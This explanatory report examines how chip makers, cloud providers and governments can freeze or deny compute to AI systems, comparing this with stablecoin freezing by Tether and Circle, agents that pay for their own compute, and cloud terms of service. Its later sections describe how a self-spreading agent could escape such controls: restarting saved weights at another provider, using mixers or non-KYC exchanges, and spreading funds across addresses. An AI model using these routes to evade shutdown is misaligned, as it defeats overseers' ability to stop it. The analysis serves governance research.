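# Freezing and Denying Compute Access: How Providers and Governments Can Cut Off AI Systems, and Who Holds That Power

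## What can be cut off, and who can do it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips, installed by the tens of thousands in data centers. Several leading AI developers rent most of the chips they use from compute providers, companies that supply processing power over a network. A provider can cut off a customer's access, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so. A cut-off may affect a whole company, one job on its rented machines, or one model that millions of people use, and it may last an hour or be permanent.

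Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a large body of data and adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Losing compute would therefore hurt both its next model and the service it sells today.

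A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They fit in a file, and anyone who gets the file can copy it. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from vLLM, which makes software for running models, puts their number at 2.8 trillion. The file is roughly 1.5 terabytes and fits on a cheap hard disk.

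The model's weights do nothing while they sit on a disk. To produce each token (a word or a piece of one), processors have to combine about 104 billion of those numbers with the text so far, which takes roughly two arithmetic operations per number, or around 200 billion per token. To do that at a useful speed, they need the weights in their own fast memory, and no single chip has room for them all. Holding one copy takes at least about one server with eight of Nvidia's largest current chips, and a service with many users needs a great many such servers. Someone who downloads the weights can't make practical use of the model without having chips or finding someone willing to rent them out.

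People who want to govern AI look to compute in large part because access to it can be cut off. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), following earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, gives four reasons why compute is a good means of control. It is concentrated, since a few companies own most of it. It is detectable, since big clusters draw as much electricity as a city. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and hours. And it is excludable, since the owner of a chip can keep other people off it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm or leaked weights.

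### The chain of control

Between the chip factory and the answer on a user's screen stand several companies, and they do not all hold the same thing.

The chip maker can refuse to sell. Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, according to Edward Fishman in *Foreign Affairs*, so its refusal would leave a buyer with poor alternatives. But a refusal withholds only future chips. Those already delivered keep working without the maker's permission, unless somebody has built a switch into the hardware. Nvidia also depends on companies further up the supply chain. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names ASML, which has a unique position in the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC, which is central to making and packaging the chips, and a small group of Korean and US firms that supply the memory. Any of them could cut off supply to the next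 stage of production. The effect would take months to reach an AI developer, and it would reach every developer that buys from the same supply chain.

The data-center owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and sometimes the chips. It can withhold these from its tenant, often a cloud company, and so from everyone who rents from that tenant, but it can't easily cut off just one of the tenant's customers. It can be hard to tell from outside which companies are involved. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that property developers or outside investors may jointly own compute that the dataset credits to a single technology company, and that Microsoft obtains some compute from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. A firm with a Microsoft contract may therefore rely on companies it doesn't know about.

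Cloud providers have the most precise control over access to compute. They run the accounts and assign the machines, so they can turn a customer away, limit how much the customer uses, stop one job or close the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers should enforce AI rules, for example by cutting off a customer that lacks a required license, refusing to deploy an unlicensed model, or disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. The paper also counts as a provider any company that supplies large-scale compute only to itself, such as Meta. Otherwise, an AI company could escape the rules by calling its own use internal.

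Cloud companies often also act as hosts, running a finished model and selling its answers to users who have no access to the machines. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI shares in the revenue from such services but has no operational control over the compute behind them, which may equal about a quarter of what OpenAI rents for itself. A host can stop offering a model to its own users but cannot stop the developer from offering the same model directly.

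The developer, last in the chain, can bar a user from its service or withdraw a model from all users at once. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 after a US export-control order, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes. A developer can withdraw a model from everyone only while it keeps the weights to itself. Moonshot can close its own Kimi K3 service, but it cannot recall copies of the published weights. Since publication, the power to stop Kimi K3 has been spread among the many owners of chips, each of which can act only against its own customers.

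### What each kind of cut-off does

Denial means refusing a customer compute before supplying it. A freeze stops a customer from using compute already supplied, and the provider can reverse it. Model withdrawal ends users' access to one model, while the developer keeps its compute and the model's weights. Denial prevents a customer from carrying out its plans, while a freeze stops a business that is already running and cuts off service to its users. Withdrawal mainly harms users, because the developer can go on training its next model.

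A cut-off can also be general or selective. A selective one targets a customer, a workload (a particular job run on the rented machines) or a model. Denial usually targets customers. For example, a cloud company checks an applicant against a sanctions list and refuses to open an account if the applicant is on it. The effect depends on who in the supply chain denies access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used some 2,300 of Nvidia's leading-edge Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. US export rules were meant to keep China from getting such chips, but renting them abroad was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. A provider can also deny a workload and keep the customer, for instance by renting a company machines for video streaming but not for a large training run.

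The choice of target matters more with a freeze, because something is already running. Suspending the customer's whole account is simple, but it stops unrelated systems, such as payroll, along with the dangerous experiment. Freezing only the dangerous workload spares the rest, but the provider must first identify it. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor their customers' workloads, although they have the technical means to do so.

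Targeting a specific model works well when one company holds the weights but poorly when the weights are public, since any customer can load the file under another name. Even a successful stop may not last, because a customer with a saved copy of its weights can restart the job on another provider's machines as soon as it finds some. One provider's freeze holds only if the other providers also deny the customer compute or have no chips to spare. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* treats enforcement as depending on a control path whose order binds both the current run and any later attempt to re-create it.

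### Who owns the chips and who rents them

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta roughly a tenth. The estimates are based on sales disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China. They measure compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed, which is only a rough guide to useful work.

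Cloud market shares measure only sales to outside customers. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Amazon had 26 percent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16. Oracle and Alibaba had 4 percent each, SpaceX (which now owns the AI developer xAI) had 3, and Anthropic and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave had 2 each. The total includes ordinary storage and databases as well as AI. Meta owns a tenth of the world's AI compute but does not appear in the figures because it has no cloud division. A provider with a small market share can still have considerable power over a particular customer. CoreWeave, for example, is one of OpenAI's main suppliers.

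Whether a leading US developer rents or owns its compute depends mostly on whether it grew within a larger company. The estimates of compute use below are Epoch AI's for December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used, in thousands of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | Mostly the parent company's |
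| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 (606–1,638) | Mostly the parent company's, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 615 (551–700) | Mostly its own |

No outside cloud company can switch off most of Google DeepMind's machines. OpenAI and Anthropic are far more exposed to such a cutoff, and both have been spreading their orders across more suppliers to reduce the risk. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April and has since leased a SpaceX data center. A developer with four or five suppliers can survive the loss of one.

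Losing compute would still hurt OpenAI. It had between 10 and 15 percent of all operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. It is hard to see which provider could take on a customer that large at short notice. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* also points out that the largest cloud companies are suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the firms that rent from them, so a provider that cuts off an AI developer may also be removing a competitor.

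All five companies at the top of the ownership list are American. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were also in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the think tank CNAS, 90 percent of the compute for frontier AI is in the United States and China combined.

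### Why control of a hub gives power

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) give the standard account of what a state can do with such a position in *Weaponised interdependence*, which deals with money and data. New members of a network tend to connect where most others already have, and companies build central systems because these are cheaper to run, so traffic comes to flow through a few hubs that nobody designed as instruments of state power. A state with authority over a hub can demand the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also shut others out of the hub or penalise their use of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. To use these powers, a state needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. In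 their case study of SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that some 11,000 financial institutions used by 2016, the United States and its allies could both monitor others and exclude them, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could monitor others on its own, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that other states be cut out.

The argument applies fairly well to compute. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton counts cloud providers among these hubs and expects stablecoin issuers, which issue digital tokens pegged to a currency, to become chokepoints too. Fishman sets a stricter test, that a state needs a near monopoly before it can cut anyone off. Two things pass it: the dollar, which is on one side of nearly 90 percent of foreign-exchange transactions, and Nvidia's chips. No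 cloud company comes close to a monopoly, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all under US jurisdiction, so the US government has much more control over rented compute than any single provider does.

The US hold on compute may be weaker than its hold on dollars, for two reasons. First, Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodity markets with many suppliers from their argument, and an hour on Oracle's chips does much the same work as an hour on Amazon's. Customers are tied to their providers by the shortage of chips and the cost of moving, and a shortage can end. Second, dependence may be mutual, and lopsided networks may even out as rivals fill the gaps, an older view that Farrell and Newman set out to rebut. American chip designers do depend on Asian factories and Dutch machines, so a cut-off at that end of the supply chain may need several governments to agree. But the figures so far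 fit Farrell and Newman's view better than the idea that networks even out. The five largest owners increased their share of AI compute in 2024 and 2025. Amazon lost three points of the cloud market in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Google gained three, and the notable newcomers to Synergy's top ten, SpaceX and Anthropic, are also American.

Cutting off a customer can also make it harder to monitor. Tan gives this as one of the arguments for letting Chinese companies keep using American clouds. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, but the agencies can no longer monitor a customer through those providers once it has lost access.

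## How stablecoin freezing works, and how far the comparison holds

Stablecoin issuers have been freezing people's tokens since 2017, now thousands of times a year, and each freeze leaves a public record. There is no comparable record for compute. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed sum, usually one dollar, out of reserves it holds. *Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* (Airre and Lijour) puts the value of all stablecoins at more than $305 billion. About 60 percent of that is USDT, issued by Tether. The second largest is USDC, issued by Tether's American rival Circle. Both companies can stop any address from spending the tokens they issue. If freezing access to chips is similar enough, anyone who wants that power can learn from these records how often a freeze works and how often it hits the wrong person.

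### The blacklist function

A person's USDT is an entry in a table of balances inside a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain together, so that no single computer can change it unnoticed. Most USDT is on two blockchains, Ethereum and Tron. Each account is an address, a string of characters that the holder controls with a secret key. To pay someone, the holder signs an instruction with that key, and the program lowers the holder's balance and raises the recipient's by the same amount.

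Before it does so, the program checks whether the paying address is on a blacklist. BlockSec's *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026), from a blockchain security company, prints the three functions that Tether uses:

1. *addBlackList* marks an address as blocked, and every later transfer out of it fails. The code's name for the person concerned is "_evilUser".
2. *removeBlackList* clears the mark and leaves the balance as it was.
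3. *destroyBlackFunds* sets the balance of a blocked address to zero and reduces the total supply of USDT by the same amount. It fails on any address that Tether has not already blocked, and no function undoes it.

To return stolen money, Tether creates new tokens in its own account and then sends them to the victim or to a government wallet. It needs no new dollars to back them, because destroying the old tokens cancels a claim on Tether's reserves without reducing the reserves.

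Only the contract's owner can call these functions. Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), which covers every freeze on Ethereum and Tron up to 12 August 2026, describes the owner as a single key held by Tether. BlockSec found that the owner is a wallet that needs several signatures, so more than one Tether official has to approve. Courts and police can't operate the blacklist directly and have to order or ask Tether to do it.

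A blocked holder can still see the money but can't spend it or redeem it, since redemption means sending the tokens to Tether. Other people can still send tokens to a blocked address. Bitquery found that $918 million had arrived at addresses after Tether blocked them, and that nearly three in ten blocked addresses had received something. The payers' wallets showed a normal, successful transfer. A block also covers only one blockchain, so Tether has to block someone twice if they hold USDT on two.

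In Circle's program for USDC, one role can block addresses and another can replace the program, but Circle controls both, according to *Stablecoin Blacklisting* by Spark, a company with its own payment network to promote. A blocked address can neither send nor receive USDC. The program has no function for destroying a blocked balance, and the lack of one has since become a matter of dispute between Circle and American prosecutors.

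### Who sets off a freeze, and what the law requires

Some freezes follow sanctions lists. OFAC, the US Treasury office that runs sanctions, publishes wallet addresses as well as names, and since December 2023 Tether has blocked the listed addresses without waiting for a request. Other freezes start with a police request. BlockSec's *$1.26 Billion Frozen* reports that a verified request from an official agency is enough, without a court order, and that in urgent cases Tether has acted on an informal email, with the paperwork to follow. Tether also blocks addresses that it suspects itself, using software that detects patterns typical of scams and thefts. Destroying tokens usually requires further authority, such as a court's forfeiture order.

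Tether doesn't publish its reasons for individual freezes, so outsiders can't determine how the freezes divide among these causes. *$1.26 Billion Frozen* calls police requests the most common route, while BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026) attributes the largest number of addresses to Tether's own risk models.

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law signed in July 2025, requires issuers to be able to carry out "lawful orders". The act's text, *119th Congress Public Law 27*, defines these as final and valid orders under federal law, from a court or an authorised agency, that require an issuer to seize, freeze, burn or prevent the transfer of its own coins. The definition, as quoted in the law-firm guide *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, also requires an order to identify the coins or accounts "with reasonable particularity" and be open to review or appeal. According to a Senate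 Banking Committee fact sheet, foreign issuers whose coins trade in the United States must have the same technical ability.

The rules on freezing stablecoins are not yet final. In April 2026 the Treasury published a draft rule, FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026). It would require issuers to be able to stop payments between people who are not their customers, as well as dealings with their own customers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the draft lets issuers choose the method. Issuers would not have to monitor payments between non-customers, according to another firm, Sidley. The rule would take effect 12 months after the Treasury completes it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). The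 GENIUS Act takes effect on 18 January 2027. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC, a federal bank regulator, completed most of its rules in October and left sanctions for later.

### Acting early or waiting for an order

The Act specifies what an issuer must do when it receives an order, but Tether and Circle disagree about what to do before then. From 2023 to 2025, Tether blocked 7,268 addresses holding $3.29 billion, while Circle blocked 372 addresses holding $109 million, according to figures that BlockSec cites. The two coins' programs are similar enough that most of the gap must come from the issuers' policies and from who uses each coin.

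In *When Open Systems Are Tested*, a statement published on 10 April 2026, Circle says it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, because "the power to freeze is also the power to chill". It also admits that the law is too slow for the threat, and asks for safe-harbor rules to protect issuers who act faster.

The statement was a reply to critics. On 1 April, hackers linked to North Korea had taken about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform. According to Spark, about $232 million of this was USDC, and Circle did not freeze it for more than six hours while the thieves moved it between blockchains through Circle's own transfer system. Victims filed a class action. Drift announced that it would switch to USDT and described a support package of up to $147.5 million, most of it from Tether. The news site AMBCrypto also reported on an analysis alleging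 that, over a longer period, Circle had frozen funds too late or failed to freeze them in cases totaling more than $420 million.

Two professors quoted in Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi* disagree about whether Circle should have acted without an order. Austin Campbell argues that the Bank Secrecy Act already protects a company that freezes funds, and that nothing protects one that fails to act on a known crime, so Circle increased its liability by waiting. Omid Malekan objects to any issuer going beyond what the law requires, because a company executive would then be making decisions for everyone who uses the coin. If Campbell is right about the law, it is unclear why Circle asked for a safe harbor. The class action may give a court the chance to rule on whether he is right.

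State prosecutors have a different complaint, that Circle won't return money it has already frozen. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed efforts to help scam victims, police say*, by the investigative journalism network ICIJ, describes a Wisconsin man who lost about 381,000 USDC to a fake investment site. A county court ordered a freeze in August 2025, and Circle complied at once. In December a judge signed a warrant telling Circle to cancel the tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff. Circle said it had no technical means to do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor. Circle calls the charge meritless and disputes the court's jurisdiction. One tracing expert told ICIJ that the company could simply update its program. Prosecutors in New York said Circle has a motive to refuse, because it earns interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens for as long as those tokens exist.

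Circle has also frozen the wrong people's wallets, even though it follows court orders. Spark reports that in March 2026 a sealed civil lawsuit led Circle to block 16 business wallets belonging to exchanges, casinos and currency-trading firms unconnected to the case. Because the case was sealed, the owners had no chance to object beforehand. Circle later restored five of the wallets, one of them within three days, after a public outcry.

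Critics fault Tether both for freezing wallets too readily and for freezing too few. ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable* reports that a wallet belonging to the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, sent at least $1.4 billion in USDT in the months after US authorities named the group a money launderer in May 2025. Tether could have frozen the wallet at any time, and a company that claims discretion to act early also has to answer for failing to act.

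### Hits, escapes and mistakes

According to BlockSec, Tether blocked 4,163 addresses on Ethereum and Tron in 2025. Together they held $1.26 billion, though a third were already empty. Tether destroyed $698 million that year, some of it from addresses it had blocked earlier. By the end of December it had unblocked 150 of the 4,163, or 3.6 percent.

Tether has released about 12 percent of the addresses it has blocked, according to Bitquery, which counts 1,303 releases among 11,045 addresses since the first freeze in 2017. Guides for USDT holders, such as EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, wrongly give the share ever released as 3.6 percent. That figure comes from a count that stopped at the end of the year and left out later releases. Bitquery's median wait for release is 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. BlockSec's median of 18 days covers only addresses that Tether blocked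 and released within the same calendar year.

The largest freeze in BlockSec's records came on 23 April 2026, when Tether worked with US authorities to block two Tron addresses holding $344 million. OFAC then listed both as property of Iran's central bank. Listing them first would have warned the owner. Stablecoin Insider's *Can Stablecoins Be Frozen?* (2026) describes a $544 million freeze for prosecutors in Istanbul in February 2026 as the largest. BlockSec's total for that month is only $141 million, so the Istanbul figure probably includes other assets or other dates.

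Bitquery found that Tether had blocked all 180 addresses on OFAC's sanctions list that appear on Ethereum and Tron. The other 10,865 blocked addresses were not on a sanctions list, so someone had to identify them first. Four in five freezes in 2026 came more than a week after the address first received money. On Ethereum, 41 percent of the money had already left when Tether froze an address within a week, compared with 88 percent when it took more than six months. On Tron, the shares were 72 and 99 percent.

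Bitquery probably overstates the importance of speed when it concludes that a freeze's success depends almost entirely on it. An address that has been in use for six months will have spent most of what it received whether or not its owner was trying to evade anyone, and Bitquery acknowledges that its figures include ordinary spending. Still, even the fastest freezes on Tron came after most of the money had gone.

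There is also a shorter delay between the decision to freeze and the freeze itself, and this one is more clearly a result of the design. One Tether official proposes a freeze on the blockchain, where anyone can read it, and the freeze takes effect only when enough others have signed. BlockSec examined 8,310 executed proposals up to February 2026. In 449 of them, the target moved money out before the freeze took effect, for a total of $215.5 million. The median time from the proposal to the first escaping payment was 77 minutes, and the fastest was three seconds, which suggests that some targets use software to monitor for proposals against them. Requiring extra signatures protects against a rogue employee or a stolen key, but it also gives the target a public warning.

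Bitquery argues that most of the 1,303 addresses Tether released were false positives, belonging to people caught up in someone else's case. Only four of them (0.3 percent) had ever carried a label linking them to crime, compared with 4 to 6 percent of the addresses still blocked. Because labels are rare in both groups, the lack of one proves little about any one person, but the gap suggests that Tether releases people for a reason. Bitquery found no published way to appeal a Tether freeze. On Ethereum, Circle has reversed 28 percent of its 808 freezes and Tether 11 percent of its 3,068. The ledger doesn't show whether Circle is more willing to correct its mistakes or makes more of them.

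### Where the comparison with compute holds and where it fails

In both compute and USDT freezes, a private company can act within minutes on an account it controls. The two differ in what the target still has afterwards.

| Point of comparison | Stablecoin freeze | Compute freeze |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Spending from one balance in the issuer's own ledger | Use of one provider's machines |
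| Copies | None, because an entry in any other ledger is worthless | Weights are a file, and a copy runs on anyone's chips |
| Can the target move? | Yes, until the block takes effect; afterwards no | Yes, even afterwards, with a saved copy and another provider |
| Speed | Minutes or hours once the issuer decides; finding the address can take months | Quick for a whole account; slower for one workload, which the provider must first find |
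| Public visibility | Anyone can see the block, and often the proposal | Usually only the provider and the customer know |
| Harm to third parties | People who pay into blocked addresses; holders who share a pooled account | The customer's users, at once; unrelated systems on the same account |
| Reversibility | The balance comes back whole unless the issuer has destroyed it | Access comes back, but the lost time does not |
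| Legal duty in the US | From January 2027, issuers must be able to freeze | Sanctions and export rules can forbid service; a general duty to be able to shut compute down is only a proposal |

The comparison is weakest in the second row, because a customer who loses compute may still have the model. A USDT balance exists only in Tether's ledger, and only Tether redeems it, so a copy of the ledger is worth nothing. In this respect, the token's closest counterpart is an hour of chip time, which one customer can use and the provider can withhold completely.

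A stablecoin issuer can freeze a holder's tokens on its own, but cutting off an AI developer that uses several compute providers requires all of them to act. Although Tether has to block Ethereum and Tron addresses separately, the same officials control both blocks. If a developer has contracts with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, each company decides separately whether to cut it off, with its own lawyers and its own reasons to keep the developer's business.

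The stablecoin record is a useful guide to the period before a freeze, when the two kinds of target are in much the same position. Tether blocked every address that a government gave it but was late for most of the others, so the difficulty lay in identifying the target. Identification will probably be harder with compute. Anyone can see every payment on a blockchain, so investigators can follow stolen money from address to address without knowing who owns the addresses. Nobody outside a cloud company can see its customers' jobs, and the company itself may have chosen not to look.

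Secrecy does give compute providers one advantage over Tether, because they can suspend an account without posting a proposal that the customer's software might read. But it also limits outside scrutiny. Bitquery could count Tether's freezes, time them and spot likely errors without Tether's help, while no researcher could do the same for cloud suspensions unless providers had to report them.

Mistakes also do more harm with compute. A trader who gets $50,000 back after 386 days has lost the use of the money for a year but still has all of it. An AI company cut off for that long would have lost its users and fallen a year behind its competitors. It could resume a training run from the last saved copy, but it could not recover the lost time, and it may owe its own customers for services it could not deliver. The harm also spreads differently. A stablecoin freeze tends to reach people who share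 something with the target. In 2022 Circle blocked contracts belonging to Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' money to hide its origin, and so froze every user's USDC in them. PYMNTS's *Token Freezes Force CFOs to Rethink Stablecoin Risk* warns that a company can also have tokens frozen because of their history before it accepted them. When an AI service loses its compute, all its users lose the service at the same time as its owner.

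Stablecoin issuers and compute providers have opposite financial incentives. If the New York prosecutors are right, an issuer makes money on a frozen balance because it keeps the interest and the holder can't redeem. A compute provider that freezes a customer loses the rent on the machines unless it rents them to somebody else. During a shortage it can do that quickly, so the freeze costs it little but is hard to reverse, because another customer is using the chips.

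All this weakens the case for copying Tether's practice of freezing funds before an order arrives. The practice makes sense for money because money can be moved in seconds and a wrongly frozen balance is still intact when it is released. A large training run can't move that quickly, because it would need thousands of free chips elsewhere and the copying alone takes time. A small model that has already begun to spread from server to server is more like stolen USDT, so the case for acting before an order arrives is much stronger there.

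### Agents that pay for their own compute

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. If it holds stablecoins and rents the machines it runs on, the compute provider can shut down those machines and the stablecoin issuer can freeze the agent's coins.

Airre and Lijour describe x402, an existing standard for such payments named after the web error code 402, "payment required". An agent asks a website for something, the site replies with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a payment attached. According to the network's own figures, it had handled more than 35 million transactions by January 2026, worth about $10 million in total, or roughly 29 cents each. Renting a data center costs far more than that. Companies called facilitators often check and carry out the payments, and they can screen them against sanctions lists. Facilitators can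 therefore stop an agent's payments, in addition to the stablecoin issuer and the compute provider.

Denton's post on the Bank of England staff blog, which gives the writer's own view rather than the Bank's, argues for using these financial controls to govern agents. Denton notes that an agent becomes far more capable once it can spend money, because it can hire people, buy advertising, or buy compute to copy itself. Most control over AI today applies to training, but a finished model can gain new abilities when people connect it to tools, and money is among the most powerful of those tools. Banks and card networks already know how to monitor and block payments. Denton therefore thinks that withdrawing access to money could serve as a de facto "kill switch" for systems that can't be shut down from a single point, and that regulators could relax the restrictions if fears about agents proved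 exaggerated.

The proposals that follow mostly set limits in advance. Agents' wallets would have to be registered, with limits on how much they could spend and what they could buy. Unusual payments would go to a human for review, and the authorities would already have the power to deny service in high-risk situations. People's own accounts would stay under the existing rules. Airre and Lijour propose something similar in software. The agent may only suggest a payment, and a separate program checks it against a mandate that fixes the type of recipient, the maximum amount and the expiry date. An agent whose mandate doesn't cover cloud rental could not buy compute, so nobody would have to freeze its funds to prevent the purchase.

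Marino and Juels (2026) raise the most serious objection in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They argue that banks can freeze ordinary money, but designers built blockchains so that no one could freeze accounts or reverse payments. Authorities can still put pressure on the exchanges where people turn crypto into dollars, and Denton relies on those exchanges too. But an agent could learn to use exchanges that don't check identities, or mixing services that hide where money came from. It may also have plenty to spend. Marino and Juels describe how an agent called Terminal of Truths promoted a joke token until its own holdings were worth more than $1 million. They add that some developers now run agents on decentralised networks, which could leave no company able to switch off the machines either.

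Issuers can freeze accounts holding USDT and USDC, and Tether has done so 11,085 times. Nobody can freeze accounts in Bitcoin or a few stablecoins. BlockSec's *Stablecoins That Cannot Be Frozen* (2026) finds two dollar-referenced tokens, LUSD and RAI, whose programs have no freeze function and no administrator who could add one. Both are tiny, with LUSD's supply between 100 and 1,000 times smaller than USDT's, and regulated exchanges mostly avoid such coins because no issuer can cooperate with the police. So far, the stablecoin market supports Denton's view that issuers are chokepoints. They are less effective chokepoints against a single small agent, because a thinly traded token can't finance a frontier training run but could pay for the server or two that the agent needs to keep running.

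Freezing an agent's USDT and stopping its machines each cover a gap in the other. A freeze doesn't affect a job the agent has already paid for, so the agent keeps running until the rental ends. Stopping the machines works at once, but a saved copy can start again at another provider. If the issuer has blocked the wallet, the copy can't pay for new machines unless it has spread its funds over other addresses and tokens, as many of Tether's targets have. Neither measure reaches an agent that runs on its owner's hardware, or one whose bills a person pays with a company credit card. Most agents today are in the second group, and for them the relevant account is the human customer's.

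## When a provider cuts off a customer on its own authority

A compute provider's right to close an account comes from its contract with the customer. Most customers accept standard terms by clicking a button, while the largest negotiate their own. The standard terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google let the provider cut off a customer before any court or regulator has reviewed the case, and limit what the provider must pay if it was wrong.

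### What the standard terms allow

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can suspend some or all of a customer's services "immediately upon notice" under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026. A customer may therefore learn of the suspension only as it happens. AWS must first reasonably determine that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or any third party, threatens AWS's systems, could expose AWS or somebody else to legal liability, or could be fraudulent. The same applies if it reasonably determines that the customer has materially breached the agreement, left a bill unpaid or become insolvent.

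Under Google Cloud's terms of April 2026, when Google learns that a customer is violating its acceptable-use policy, it asks for a correction and waits 24 hours before suspending anything. Read literally, another clause lets Google skip the 24 hours. It allows immediate suspension to protect Google's systems or other customers, to comply with the law, or because the customer has broken one of a list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable-use policy. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, found that Google widened its powers again in September, so that it may now terminate at once for a material breach that it reasonably considers impossible to cure.

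Microsoft accepts the strictest limits on suspending customers, in a subscription agreement dated March 2019 and still posted in September 2026. It may suspend only the minimum necessary part of a paying customer's service, and only for as long as necessary. It must give notice first, unless it reasonably believes it must act immediately.

| Term | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
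| Usual warning before a suspension | None required | 24 hours to correct a policy violation | Notice of unstated length; 30 days for unpaid bills |
| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | No such right over a paid subscription in the termination clause |
| Stored data | Kept for 30 days after termination, with important exceptions | Access ends with the contract, unless the parties agreed otherwise | Microsoft may delete it if the customer has not fixed the problem within 60 days of suspension |
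| Limit on what a customer can recover | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months |

These terms already allow a provider to stop some dangerous AI systems. An AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers is a security risk to third parties, so AWS could shut it down. Google bans "High Risk Activities", meaning uses that could reasonably be expected to lead to death, injury or damage. A training run that might produce a dangerous model is a harder case, because it has not yet harmed anyone and the suspension clauses do not mention what a model can do. The provider could argue that the run creates a risk of liability, or it could cut off the customer with 30 days' notice and no reason, though the run may finish in that time.

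The rules on stored data matter because a customer that can retrieve its model weights can run the model elsewhere. AWS promises not to delete a customer's data for 30 days after the contract ends, and to let a customer that has paid its bills retrieve it. The promise does not apply if AWS ends the contract for cause, because a technology partner changed its terms, or because of a government "request", which need not be an order. In the last two cases, the customer may have done nothing wrong. A developer that keeps its only copy of the weights with one provider could lose the model as well as access to the machines.

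A customer that wins a claim for wrongful suspension would still recover little under these terms. All three companies exclude lost profits or revenue and cap damages at a year's fees. A start-up that pays a cloud company $2 million a year and earns $20 million from the service it runs there could usually recover at most $2 million. A suspended AWS customer must also pay any fees that AWS bills during the suspension.

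Large AI developers are probably better protected, but outsiders can rarely check. Google states that its standard terms do not apply to customers with a separately signed agreement. Anthropic published some of its supply and financing contracts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. It blacked out large parts of them, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

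### How providers have used the power

Four well-known cases show how much cut-offs can differ. Three involved ordinary hosting or office software, and the fourth involved both data storage and AI services. None of them stopped an AI developer's training run.

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Notice | Time to effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Parler, January 2021 | Violent posts on Parler, a social network | AWS | Just over a day | Just over a day | A judge refused an injunction; Parler returned with another host after about five weeks |
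| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, September 2025 | Press reports of mass surveillance | Microsoft, after a review | Microsoft told the defense ministry before it told the public | Seven weeks after the first report | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
| Microsoft and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions on the prosecutor | Disputed | Microsoft says it was in contact with the court throughout | Within about three months of the sanctions | The prosecutor switched to a Swiss email service |
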